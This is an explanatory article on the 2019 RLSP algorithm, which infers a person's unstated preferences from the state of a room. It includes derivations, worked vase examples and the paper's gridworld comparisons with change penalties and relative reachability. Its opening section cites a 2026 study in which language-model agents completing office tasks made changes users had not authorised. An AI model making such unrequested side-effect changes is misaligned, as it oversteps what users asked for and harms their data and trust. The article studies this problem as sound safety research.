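# Reward Learning by Simulating the Past: the 2019 algorithm for inferring preferences from the state of the world

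## Why the state of a room is evidence of what its owner wants

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is an algorithm that infers some of what a person wants from a single observation of a place where they have been living or working. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced it in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) as an aid to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to act so as to maximize a numerical reward. People who write down that reward leave things out. RLSP recovers part of what is missing by working backwards from the state of the place to what the person was probably doing there before the robot arrived.

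The usual illustration is a room with a vase in it. Alice asks a household robot to go to the purple door, and her request becomes a reward for being at that door and nothing else. The shortest path runs through the vase, so the robot takes that path and breaks it. The robot is not malfunctioning, and its model of the room may predict the breakage exactly. But its reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so it will go through the vase to save even one step.

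Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect, meaning a change that the robot causes while pursuing its goal and that the reward does not cover. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and no designer will think of everything. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest.

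Researchers still study side effects of this sort, now in agents that are language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised (4.1% when counting only tasks with unambiguous instructions).

### Why people leave things out

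People forget to mention a vase because it is already the way they want it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns one unit of reward for each dish it serves. The robot could track dirt and oil onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, or keep serving during a power cut. Hardly anyone would think to tell a waiter not to knock over the wine cabinet, because human waiters already avoid doing that.

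Shah and colleagues compare this omission to the frame problem, which researchers in logic-based AI ran into in the 1960s. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone then paints a red object blue and moves it into the garden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, the two rules don't imply that the object is still blue, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add another rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that comes to almost M × N extra rules, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to mention. Logicians have since more or less solved the technical problem by finding compact ways to state that things stay the same by default.

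Wishes about what should stay the same are the counterpart of those extra rules, and they too far outnumber the instructions about what to do. But while the logic program lacks a statement of what *will* stay the same, the robot in Alice's room can predict that and lacks only a statement of what *should*. A default rule of inertia doesn't help the robot, because walking through a vase does break it.

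### The argument from the intact vase

Alice has told the robot nothing about the vase, but she has been walking around it for some time. When the robot arrives, the vase is whole. If Alice had wanted it broken, she would have broken it by now. If she had not cared either way, she would have taken the quickest path and sooner or later knocked it over. An intact vase would be surprising in either case, but it is what one would expect if she wanted it whole and went around it. So she probably cares about the vase, and the robot should go around it too.

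Shah and Krasheninnikov call Alice's caring about the vase "the only consistent explanation" for its being intact, which is a little too strong. Even if she didn't care, she might have been lucky enough not to break it, or her errands might seldom have taken her past it. The more chances she had to break the vase, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it.

The robot learns next to nothing from the carpets in the same room, because walking on a carpet leaves no mark. The room would look the same whether Alice likes the feel of carpet, avoids it or has never thought about it. The robot also learns little from a dusty vase. Dust settles on its own, so a dusty vase is compatible with almost any set of preferences, and the robot has no reason to conclude that Alice likes her vases dusty.

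The informative features of a room are those that took some effort to produce or maintain. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of a person who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. Most people would immediately move more carefully, even if they had never seen one before and although evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for it. They can infer that someone stacked the cards and would not have gone to the trouble without caring about the result. The same reasoning can identify tasks that need doing. A basket of apples next to an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked, which could give a robot a reason to pick more.

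All of this depends on knowing how the world works. The robot has to know that broken vases stay broken, that dust builds up on its own, and that apples don't end up in baskets unless someone puts them there. Otherwise it cannot separate what Alice did from what would have happened without her.

Amodei and colleagues had already remarked that side effects are likely to be harmful on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. They suggested giving a robot a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. That belief treats all changes alike, whereas Shah and colleagues use the particular state the robot finds to infer which changes would be bad.

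### Why doing nothing seems safe

The argument explains why many people have the intuition that a robot in doubt should do nothing. If Alice has already arranged the room to suit herself, most changes will make it worse, so doing nothing will usually be among the better options. This advantage comes from the work she has put into the room, and inaction would not have it in a place that nobody had arranged.

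Several proposals turn the intuition into a rule by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. In the crudest version, the penalty grows with the difference between the current state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot with this penalty would resist every source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. More careful versions, such as relative reachability, compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. These still penalise the robot for changes that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot sent to get coffee, which might go out and buy a cup because making one at home would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker.

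An inferred reward can penalize broken vases but not used coffee grounds, provided that the state of the house supports the distinction. Unlike a penalty on all change, it can therefore allow changes the owner wants.

The state of a room is also biased evidence. The algorithm assumes Alice has already shaped the room to her wishes, so the reward that best explains the room will tend to favour leaving it as it is. Shah calls this a status quo bias in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a doctoral dissertation on the same idea, and concludes that a robot will usually need other information about what people want before it changes anything. The state of the world complements what people say fairly well. People are good at saying what they want done but bad at listing what they want left alone, and Shah's theoretical analysis finds that the state of the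 world is especially informative about what they want left alone.

### From the argument to a calculation

Shah and colleagues make the argument precise by modeling the room as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where Alice is standing and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as stepping left. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability that she chooses each action in each state. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* T.

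The reward depends on *features*, which are measured properties of a state. The vase room has features for the number of broken vases, for standing on a carpet and for being at each of the doors. Each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s)

Here f(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is the list of weights. A reward of this form is *linear*. If the weight is +1 for being at the purple door, −3 for each broken vase and 0 for carpets, then standing at the purple door with one broken vase in the room is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The reward Alice gave the robot has +1 for the purple door and 0 for everything else. A weight of 0 means that a feature doesn't matter, but Alice's reward has zeros only because she hadn't thought about those features. RLSP uses the state of the room to estimate her true weights.

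*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a person's behaviour and infers the weights of the reward they were pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning normally requires demonstrations, which are records of the states a person passed through and usually the actions they took. RLSP has only the last state of one such record, so it accounts for the pasts that could have led there and searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable.

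Any inference of this kind needs an assumption about how wishes turn into behaviour. If the robot assumed that Alice always acts perfectly, one clumsy step would refute every sensible theory of what she wants. Shah and colleagues follow a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 and treat her as *Boltzmann-rational*. She chooses at random, but better actions are more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

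The sum runs over all actions a′ available to her in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state. It equals the reward she can expect from then on if she keeps choosing the same way, plus a bonus for the randomness of her later choices.

Suppose Alice is walking to a door and a vase is in her way. Going straight through, which breaks the vase, has a value of 5, and going around has a value of 4 because it takes one step longer. If she does not care about the vase, she goes straight through with probability exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(4)), or about 73%, and goes around 27% of the time. Now suppose she counts a broken vase as a loss of 3. The value of the straight route drops to 2, and the probability that she goes around rises to exp(4) / (exp(2) + exp(4)), or about 88%. Only the gap between the values matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the probabilities. With a gap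 of 0.1, she would choose each route about half the time.

An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it the longer she has been in the room. With these numbers, if she faces the same choice on three errands, the vase survives all three about 2% of the time when she is indifferent to it and about 68% of the time when she cares.

### Where the idea came from and what it was for

The work first appeared as *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State* at the Learning by Instruction workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2018. Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan then published the full paper at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2019. Shah and Krasheninnikov also wrote a less technical account for the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) blog, and the robotics site Robohub reprinted it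 on 12 February 2019. Two days later, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, where Shah was a graduate student, announced that post in *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), along with one Shah had written for the AI Alignment Forum.

Learning from the state of a room was appealing partly because it takes no extra time from Alice, who produced that state while going about her own affairs. Other methods learn what people want from demonstrations, ratings or comparisons, which all take people's time. Lindner and Shah mention one that needed 750 human comparisons to teach a simulated cheetah to run forward.

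Shah and colleagues wanted to show that the first state a robot sees contains usable information about human preferences, which other researchers had been ignoring. Because they were demonstrating this rather than proposing RLSP for use in household robots, they accepted two assumptions they called unrealistic: the robot knows the dynamics completely, and a person has chosen the features by hand. They were optimistic that later work could relax both.

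## How a reward is inferred from one observed state

The most direct way to use the argument about the vase would be to test every reward Alice could have. For each one, a computer would simulate what she would have done before the robot arrived and check whether the room could have ended up as the robot found it. The rewards that pass would be the candidates for what she wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov call this procedure "completely intractable" and use it only to explain the idea. There are infinitely many possible sets of weights, and for each one there are an enormous number of things Alice might have done.

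A Boltzmann-rational Alice sometimes makes mistakes, so almost any reward could have led to almost any room, and a pass-or-fail check would rule out very few rewards. Rewards differ only in how likely they make each room. RLSP therefore calculates the probability of the observed state under one set of reward weights, then adjusts the weights step by step to increase that probability.

### How Alice chooses at each step

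RLSP counts time back from the robot's arrival. Alice begins in the starting state s_-T, acts at times −T to −1, and leaves the room in the observed state s_0. The value of an action depends on how much time is left, so the values and the policy carry a time index t:

Q_t(s, a) = θᵀf(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_(t+1)(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

In the first line, the value of an action is the reward for the current state plus the average value of the possible next states under the dynamics P. The second line combines the action values into a value for the state by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. This is a "soft" maximum, a little above the largest value, which ordinary planning would use. When going straight through the vase had a value of 5 and going around it 4, the soft maximum was 5.31, so the chance that Alice goes straight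 through is exp(5 − 5.31), or 73%. The calculation, known as soft value iteration, sets V_1 to zero and works backwards from time 0 to time −T.

These formulas come from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) looked for a policy that would produce the same features as a set of demonstrations, in the same amounts. People demonstrate tasks imperfectly, so usually no optimal policy does this, but many partly random ones do. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random of these because a model should assume no more than the data require. The policy above is the solution to this problem, and the weights θ are the multipliers that enforce the match.

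"Causal" means that the randomness of each action is measured given only what the person knew when she took it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows why this matters when outcomes depend on chance. An older method maximizes the randomness of the whole sequence, including the environment's randomness. It therefore favours actions with uncertain results, so the person it models takes risky shortcuts too readily.

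### The probability of the observed state

With the policy in hand, the probability of any one past is a product: the probability of the starting state, then the probability of each action and of each resulting state. Adding this up over every past that ends in s_0 gives the probability of the observed state, also called the likelihood of θ:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(s_-T) Π π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

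The product runs from t = −T to t = −1. If the robot knows which state Alice started in, p(s_-T) is 1 for that state and 0 for the rest. Otherwise, p(s_-T) spreads probability over the possible starting states.

This example was made for this text and is not one of the paper's environments. A room holds one intact vase, and at each of T steps Alice can either keep it or break it. A broken vase stays broken. Both actions remain available after that, but neither changes anything. The only feature is "broken", with weight θ.

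Write x for exp(θ). Because nothing here depends on chance, the probability of a past is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so each state with a broken vase contributes a factor of x. With T = 3, one past keeps the vase throughout and has weight 1. One past breaks it on the last step and has weight x. If Alice breaks it on the second step, she has two possible actions left on the third, which gives two pasts with weight x² each. If she breaks it on the first, there are four pasts with weight x³ each. So

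p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + x + 2x² + 4x³)

Suppose the robot considers only three possible weights and initially assigns them equal probability. After it sees the intact vase, the posterior probability of each weight is that weight's likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods.

| θ | p(intact), T = 3 | Posterior, T = 3 | p(intact), T = 1 | Posterior, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (she wants it whole) | 0.544 | 80% | 0.731 | 49% |
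| 0 (she doesn't care) | 0.125 | 18% | 0.500 | 33% |
| +1 (she wants it broken) | 0.010 | 1.5% | 0.269 | 18% |

Alice is most careful at the start. At θ = −1 and T = 3, she keeps the vase with probability 89% on the first step, 83% on the second and 73% on the third, because a vase that breaks early lowers her reward for more steps.

The numbers also depend on Alice still having two actions after the vase breaks. If she had only one, an indifferent Alice would leave the vase intact 40% of the time instead of 12.5%. The soft maximum is higher when more actions are available, so the model gives her a slight preference for states with more actions.

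### Which way to move the weights

RLSP improves its estimate by gradient ascent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the logarithm of the likelihood rises as that weight increases. The algorithm moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the gradient, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Since the likelihood is a sum over pasts τ that end in s_0, so is its gradient:

∇ ln p(s_0) = Σ ∇p(τ) / p(s_0) = Σ [p(τ) / p(s_0)] ∇ ln p(τ) = Σ p(τ | s_0) ∇ ln p(τ)

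The middle step uses the rule that the slope of a quantity equals the quantity times the slope of its logarithm. For each past that could have led to the observed state, Shah and colleagues work out how inverse reinforcement learning would adjust the weights if that past were a demonstration. They then average these adjustments, counting each past in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights.

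For a single past, θ affects only Alice's choices, so the gradient is the sum of the slopes of Q_t − V_t over her steps. The slope of V_t(s) turns out to be F_t(s), the total amount of each feature that she can expect from state s until the robot arrives. Each step therefore contributes

g_t(s, a) = f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) F_(t+1)(s′) − F_t(s)

The first two terms are the features she could expect after choosing action a, and the last is what she could expect before choosing. So an action raises the weights of the features it made more likely.

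When the environment's transitions are deterministic, the contributions sum to the feature counts along the past minus the feature counts expected from its starting state. In the illustration with T = 3 and θ = 0, all eight pasts are equally likely and contain 2.125 broken-vase states on average. The past that leaves the vase intact contains none, so the gradient is 0 − 2.125 = −2.125 and the weight on broken vases falls.

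If the robot had found the vase broken, it would have averaged over seven possible pasts, which contain a mean of 17/7, or about 2.43, broken-vase states. The gradient would then be 2.43 − 2.125, or about +0.30. A broken vase raises the weight far less than an intact one lowers it, because an indifferent Alice would break the vase seven times out of eight.

### Correcting for luck

"Observed minus expected" is the gradient that Ziebart and colleagues give, and with many demonstrations it works even when outcomes depend on chance, because good and bad luck cancel out. A single past may contain nothing but bad luck. Shah and colleagues therefore derived the exact gradient, which adds one more term to the difference:

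Σ [ Σ P(s′ | s_t, a_t) F_(t+1)(s′) − F_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) ]

The outer sum has one term for each of Alice's steps. Each term adds the features she could have expected after her action and subtracts those she could expect from the state that actually followed.

Suppose Alice's only possible action is to close the door, and the draught, which has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase, does so. She made no choice, so the broken vase is no evidence of what she wants and the gradient should be zero. The observed number of broken vases minus the expected number is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which would wrongly suggest that she likes broken vases. The extra term is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which brings the gradient to zero.

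Lindner and Shah later left this term out of their version for larger environments because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero. It averages to zero over everything that could have happened, but not over only the pasts that lead to one observed state. In the draught example, there is only one such past, and it needs the whole correction.

### Adding up the pasts without listing them

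If Alice chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. Two pasts that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so RLSP can merge them and keep only their totals instead of going through every sequence. This technique, dynamic programming, needs one pass backwards through time and one forwards.

The backward pass computes the policy by soft value iteration, and then the expected features. These start from F_0(s) = f(s) and follow

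F_t(s) = f(s) + Σ π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) F_(t+1)(s′)

With F known, g_t(s, a) follows for every state and action. The forward pass then keeps two running totals for each state. One is p_t(s), the probability that Alice is in state s at time t. The other, G_t(s), covers all the pasts that reach s by time t, and adds up the probability of each multiplied by its gradient so far:

p_(t+1)(s′) = Σ p_t(s) π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

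G_(t+1)(s′) = Σ π_t(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [p_t(s) g_t(s, a) + G_t(s)]

Both sums run over all states s and actions a. The bracket in the second sum adds the newest step's contribution to the total carried over from earlier steps. G starts at zero, and after the last step the gradient is G_0(s_0) / p_0(s_0).

The following calculation is for the intact vase with T = 3 and θ = 0, where Alice keeps or breaks it with probability ½ each time.

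| Time t | F_t(intact) | g_t(intact, keep) | p_t(intact) | G_t(intact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.125 | −0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.4375 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4063 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.125 | −0.2656 |

For example, the second entry in the last column is ½ × (1 × −0.875 + 0) = −0.4375. Dividing the final −0.2656 by 0.125 gives −2.125, the same gradient as before.

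A room with 100 states, five actions and 20 steps has only 10,000 combinations of state, action and time. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. But the algorithm still has to visit every state, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten vases that can each be whole or broken give 1,024 arrangements for every place Alice might stand.

### One best estimate, or a range of them

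Gradient ascent searches for a single set of weights, which, without a prior, is the set that makes the observed state most probable. In the illustration, no such weight exists. The more Alice minds a broken vase, the more likely the vase is to survive, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as θ falls, and the algorithm would keep lowering θ forever.

A prior over the weights prevents this. RLSP adds the gradient of the log prior to the gradient of the likelihood, which penalizes extreme weights. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the two gradients cancel at about θ = −0.92. With a standard deviation of 3, they cancel at about −1.95. The weight is negative because the vase is intact, but the size of the weight depends heavily on the prior.

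Gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum of the log-likelihood that is lower than the global one. This can't happen when the whole past is recorded and the reward is linear. It can happen when the past is hidden, because the algorithm weights possible pasts by its current estimate of Alice's reward, and a bad estimate can give more weight to pasts that seem to confirm it.

To show how sure the robot should be, Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that approximates the whole posterior instead of giving a single estimate. It uses Metropolis sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm starts from random weights θ and multiplies their likelihood by their prior probability. It then proposes slightly different weights θ′ and calculates the same product for them. If the product is higher for θ′, it moves there. If the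 product is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays at θ. It then records its current weights and repeats the process. In the long run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

If the prior is flat, the sampler in the illustration accepts a proposed move from θ = −1 to θ = 0 with probability 0.125 / 0.544, or 23%, and always accepts the reverse move. It has to run soft value iteration again for each proposal.

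Shah and colleagues averaged the samples, which discards most of the extra information a posterior has over a single estimate. In initial experiments, sampling was slower and noisier than gradient ascent, and they did not test it further. They suggested that a robot could use the full posterior to plan cautiously around features it was unsure of, or to ask Alice when a preference it was sure of conflicted with her instructions.

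Cognitive scientists have used sampling more, because they want to model how unsure people are when they look at a scene. In earlier work, Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the observed state, which took over 300,000 journeys per goal in a 7 × 7 grid. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), Chandra, Chen and colleagues instead extended each journey backwards from the observed state, so that none missed it, and got comparable results from ten journeys. But their algorithm evaluates a short list of possible goals one at a time, whereas RLSP has to set a list of continuous weights.

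### The state as Alice's choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a different likelihood. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, as a choice from a set of options, with better options exponentially more likely. For the state of a room, the options are all the states in which Alice could have left it. The value of a state is R(s), the average total reward of the pasts that end there, with every past counting equally:

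P(s | θ) = exp(β R(s)) / Σ exp(β R(s′))

The sum runs over all possible states s′, and β measures how reliably Alice picks the better option. Like RLSP's likelihood, this one can be multiplied by the likelihoods of demonstrations or corrections, which lets the robot learn from all of them together, provided the observations are independent given the reward.

The two formulas look alike, but RLSP takes the exponential for each past and then adds up the results, while Jeon and colleagues average the rewards before taking the exponential. They note that the two formulas would agree only if probabilities rose linearly with reward instead of exponentially.

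In the vase illustration, averaging discards the fact that seven pasts break the vase and only one keeps it intact. With β = 1, an indifferent Alice is now modeled as keeping the vase intact half the time instead of an eighth of the time, so its survival is no longer surprising. The posterior probabilities of θ = −1, 0 and +1 become 61%, 33% and 5%, compared with 80%, 18% and 1.5% under RLSP.

The restatement also treats states that come about easily as stronger evidence of Alice's preferences than they are. If the robot finds the vase broken, RLSP gives a 43% probability that Alice wanted it broken, while the restatement gives 61%. The same problem arises with a dusty vase that she could have cleaned, because the restatement does not account for the fact that most of what she might have done would have left it dusty.

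## The gridworld experiments and their baselines

RLSP has a status quo bias, so the reward it infers will very probably rate the observed state as highly as any other. Because the robot starts in that state, it will often do nothing if it follows only this reward. Shah and colleagues point out that this would not make a very interesting test.

They instead tested RLSP on the job they had in mind for it, which is to fill gaps in instructions. The tests take place in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. Each has a true reward, covering everything Alice wants from the robot, and a specified reward, which in all but one case leaves part of that out. In the room with the vase, according to Lindner and Shah, the specified reward has a weight of 1 for being at the purple door, and the true reward adds a weight of −1 for each broken vase. RLSP receives the observed state and,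 in the experiments described here, the state in which Alice started. The robot then plans with the sum of the two rewards:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_Alice is the list of inferred weights, θ_spec is the list of specified weights, and λ sets how much the instruction counts. Shah and colleagues measured the true reward the resulting plan earned as a fraction of the maximum any plan could earn.

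If λ is too small, the robot stays put, and if it is too large, the robot ignores what it has inferred. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that RLSP infers a reward of −0.9 for each broken vase and +0.5 for standing where Alice finished. The robot has 20 steps and can reach the purple door in four by going through the vase or in five by going around it. Leaving for the door is worthwhile once λ exceeds about 0.6. Breaking the vase to save a step is worthwhile only when λ exceeds about 17, because the penalty for the broken vase applies at every remaining step.

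Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method, including the baselines. Lindner and Shah later wrote that there is no clear way to set λ because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. They put the weight on the inferred reward instead and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they knew the specified rewards they had chosen would lead to bad behaviour. That knowledge about the instructions would not be available to a robot in a real house.

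### What RLSP was compared with

The simplest baseline is a robot that treats the specified reward as the true one. Another subtracts a penalty for any change in the features:

r(s) = θ_specᵀf(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s_0)‖

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the current features and those of the observed state. The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its description of the method shows that the term is meant to be a penalty.

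The most sophisticated baseline is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It penalizes the robot for losing options. At each step it compares the current state s_t with s′_t, the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing:

d(s_t) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states s of the environment. In the version Shah and colleagues used, R(x; y) is the probability that the robot can ever get from state x to state y if it tries. The robot's reward falls by d times a chosen weight.

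For example, a room with 50 squares and one vase has 100 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all of them. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the 50 in which the vase is broken, so d is 0.5. With two vases there are 200 states, and d is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to grow with each broken vase because a simpler penalty, for making the original state unreachable, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In their own tests, the version that Shah and colleagues chose was among the best performers, so it was a strong baseline for RLSP. Both methods require known dynamics, but relative reachability doesn't require hand-picked features.

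Shah and colleagues reported these results:

| Environment | Specified reward only | Change penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Toy train | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Apple collection | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Batteries, easy | ✓ | ≈ | ≈ | ✓ |
| Batteries, hard | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Far-away vase | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

A tick means the robot behaved as Alice wanted. The ≈ sign means it did so only when the penalty had a small weight.

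RLSP passes five of the six tests and no baseline passes more than three outright, but the count means little. Shah and colleagues built the environments to show particular properties of their method, generally one per property. They also chose Alice's starting state and the observed state, so the tests used no real person's behaviour. A single pass shows that the algorithm can do something, but not how often it would. RLSP also had more information than the baselines, which don't use where Alice started or how long she was there.

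### The vase and the toy train

In the room with the vase, RLSP infers a negative weight for broken vases, so the robot goes around the vase. The robot also goes around it under both baseline penalties. The deviation penalty applies because breaking the vase would change the "broken vases" feature, and the reachability penalty applies because every state with an intact vase would become unreachable.

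RLSP also mistakenly infers a small positive weight for carpets, which does no harm in this room. Alice has no feelings about carpets, but the likely routes from her starting state to her door mostly cross them, so liking carpet helps a little to explain where she ended up.

The second environment adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. It has new features for whether the train is broken and for each possible train location. The specified reward still covers only the purple door. RLSP infers that broken trains and broken vases are bad. It puts no weight on any train location, because the train would have moved regardless of what Alice wanted.

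The robot with the change penalty immediately breaks the train to keep it where it was. If the penalty uses straight-line distance, a train that has moved on changes two location features, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, at every step. A broken train in its original place changes one feature, so the penalty is 1. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. In their example, a robot penalized for departures from the starting state takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt as it moves towards a hungry customer. A robot using relative reachability doesn't break the train, because the train would also have moved if the robot had done nothing.

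Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere as well, since it also relies on the state in which the robot starts. The toy train experiment is some evidence against this. RLSP uses its knowledge of the dynamics to give weight only to features that Alice's behaviour can explain, rather than penalizing distance from the observed state. But the train was simple, its track was known, and the designers had supplied a separate feature for each of its locations. Krakovna and colleagues' other criticism, that a method relying on such features is not general, still applies.

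### Apples and batteries

Two of the environments test whether RLSP can infer what the robot should do, which a penalty on change cannot do. The first has three apple trees and a basket that was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The features are the number of apples in baskets, the number on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and each location where the robot could be. The specified reward is zero, so the robot can infer what to do only from the observed state.

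RLSP infers a positive weight for apples in the basket, a negative weight for apples on trees and a small positive weight for carrying an apple. Only the first is part of the true reward. The other two arise because every apple in the basket had to be picked from a tree and carried there. All three weights favor moving apples from trees to the basket, so the robot picks apples.

A robot that follows only the inferred reward does not always stand still. A linear reward cannot make two apples the ideal number, because if apples in the basket have a positive weight, three are better than two. Whether RLSP preserves what Alice has done or continues it therefore depends on the features. The robot leaves the intact room alone because the number of broken vases is already zero, but it keeps collecting apples because their number can always go up.

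The baselines could not succeed here because of how the test was designed. The specified reward is zero, so a robot that follows only that reward rates every plan equally, and adding a penalty can only make a change score lower than doing nothing. Shah and colleagues also doubt that robots should learn tasks this way, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

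The battery environment gives a fairer comparison. It has the same train, now unbreakable, and no vases or carpets. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The robot can pick up batteries and put them in the train, but nobody replaces used batteries. There were two spare batteries when Alice started, and one is left when the robot arrives. The true reward is for the robot being at the purple door and for the train running. The specified reward covers both in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

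A robot that follows the specified reward passes the easy version and lets the train run down in the hard one. Both penalties count picking up a battery as a side effect. With either penalty, the robot passes the easy version only if the penalty is small enough for the reward to outweigh it, and it fails the hard version because nothing in its reward favours keeping the train running. With RLSP, the robot picks up the battery and waits at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery.

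RLSP succeeds even though it gets Alice's preferences partly wrong. It infers that she likes the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries around. Putting a battery in the train satisfies both preferences, so they are hard to distinguish from one observed state. The mistaken dislike of batteries is harmless while the train is the only place a battery can go. If the robot could also throw batteries away, the same reward weight would give it a reason to do so.

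### The vase Alice never went near

In the last environment, the vase is far from Alice's shortest route but directly on the robot's. RLSP infers a weight close to zero for broken vases, and the robot walks through the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken this vase only by making a long detour. Such detours are unlikely whatever she thinks of vases, so they contribute little to the likelihood, and the intact vase provides almost no evidence of her preferences. With either penalty, the robot avoids the vase, because the penalties need no evidence about Alice.

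The 2019 paper presents this as a limitation of RLSP, while Lindner and Shah write that an algorithm *should not* learn anything significant about the vase in this room. These judgments are compatible, because the inference is correct but acting on it causes a problem. The room contains almost no information about whether Alice minds. However, RLSP would also assign a weight of zero if it had good evidence that Alice didn't care, and the planner handles both cases the same way.

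The full posterior would distinguish them, because without evidence the posterior for the vase's weight would be about as wide as the prior. The far-away vase also suggests that a mild penalty on change could usefully supplement RLSP where Alice's past behaviour is uninformative.

### When the two rewards conflict

Adding the rewards is a stopgap, because Alice usually gives an instruction when she wants something to change, and the inferred reward works against that change. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, Alice has let her room get messy, so the inferred reward will not favour tidying it, even if she has just told the robot to tidy up.

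In an appendix, Shah and colleagues compare adding the inferred and specified rewards with a method that seems more principled. They centre RLSP's Gaussian prior on the specified reward instead of zero, then use the reward RLSP infers as the final reward. This assumes that Alice's own reward was probably close to the one she gave the robot. The assumption is doubtful, because she would be unlikely to ask for a change she had already made, so the two rewards differ in a predictable way. But if the prior did not favour the specified reward, the robot would have no reason to carry out the instruction.

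The two methods are closely related. Both give final weights of the form θ_spec + δ, where δ is a correction that the prior keeps small. Adding the rewards with λ = 1 requires δ alone to explain the observed state, whereas centring the prior on θ_spec requires θ_spec + δ to explain it, as if Alice had been pursuing the robot's task as well as her own goals.

Shah and colleagues compared the methods in the vase, train and battery environments. They left out the apples environment, where the specified reward is zero and the methods are identical. For each method they varied the standard deviation of the prior, which controls how large the correction can become. An optimal planner often behaved identically over a range of settings and then changed abruptly, so they also used planners with some randomness, which made small differences visible. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence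 that addition was slightly more robust. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

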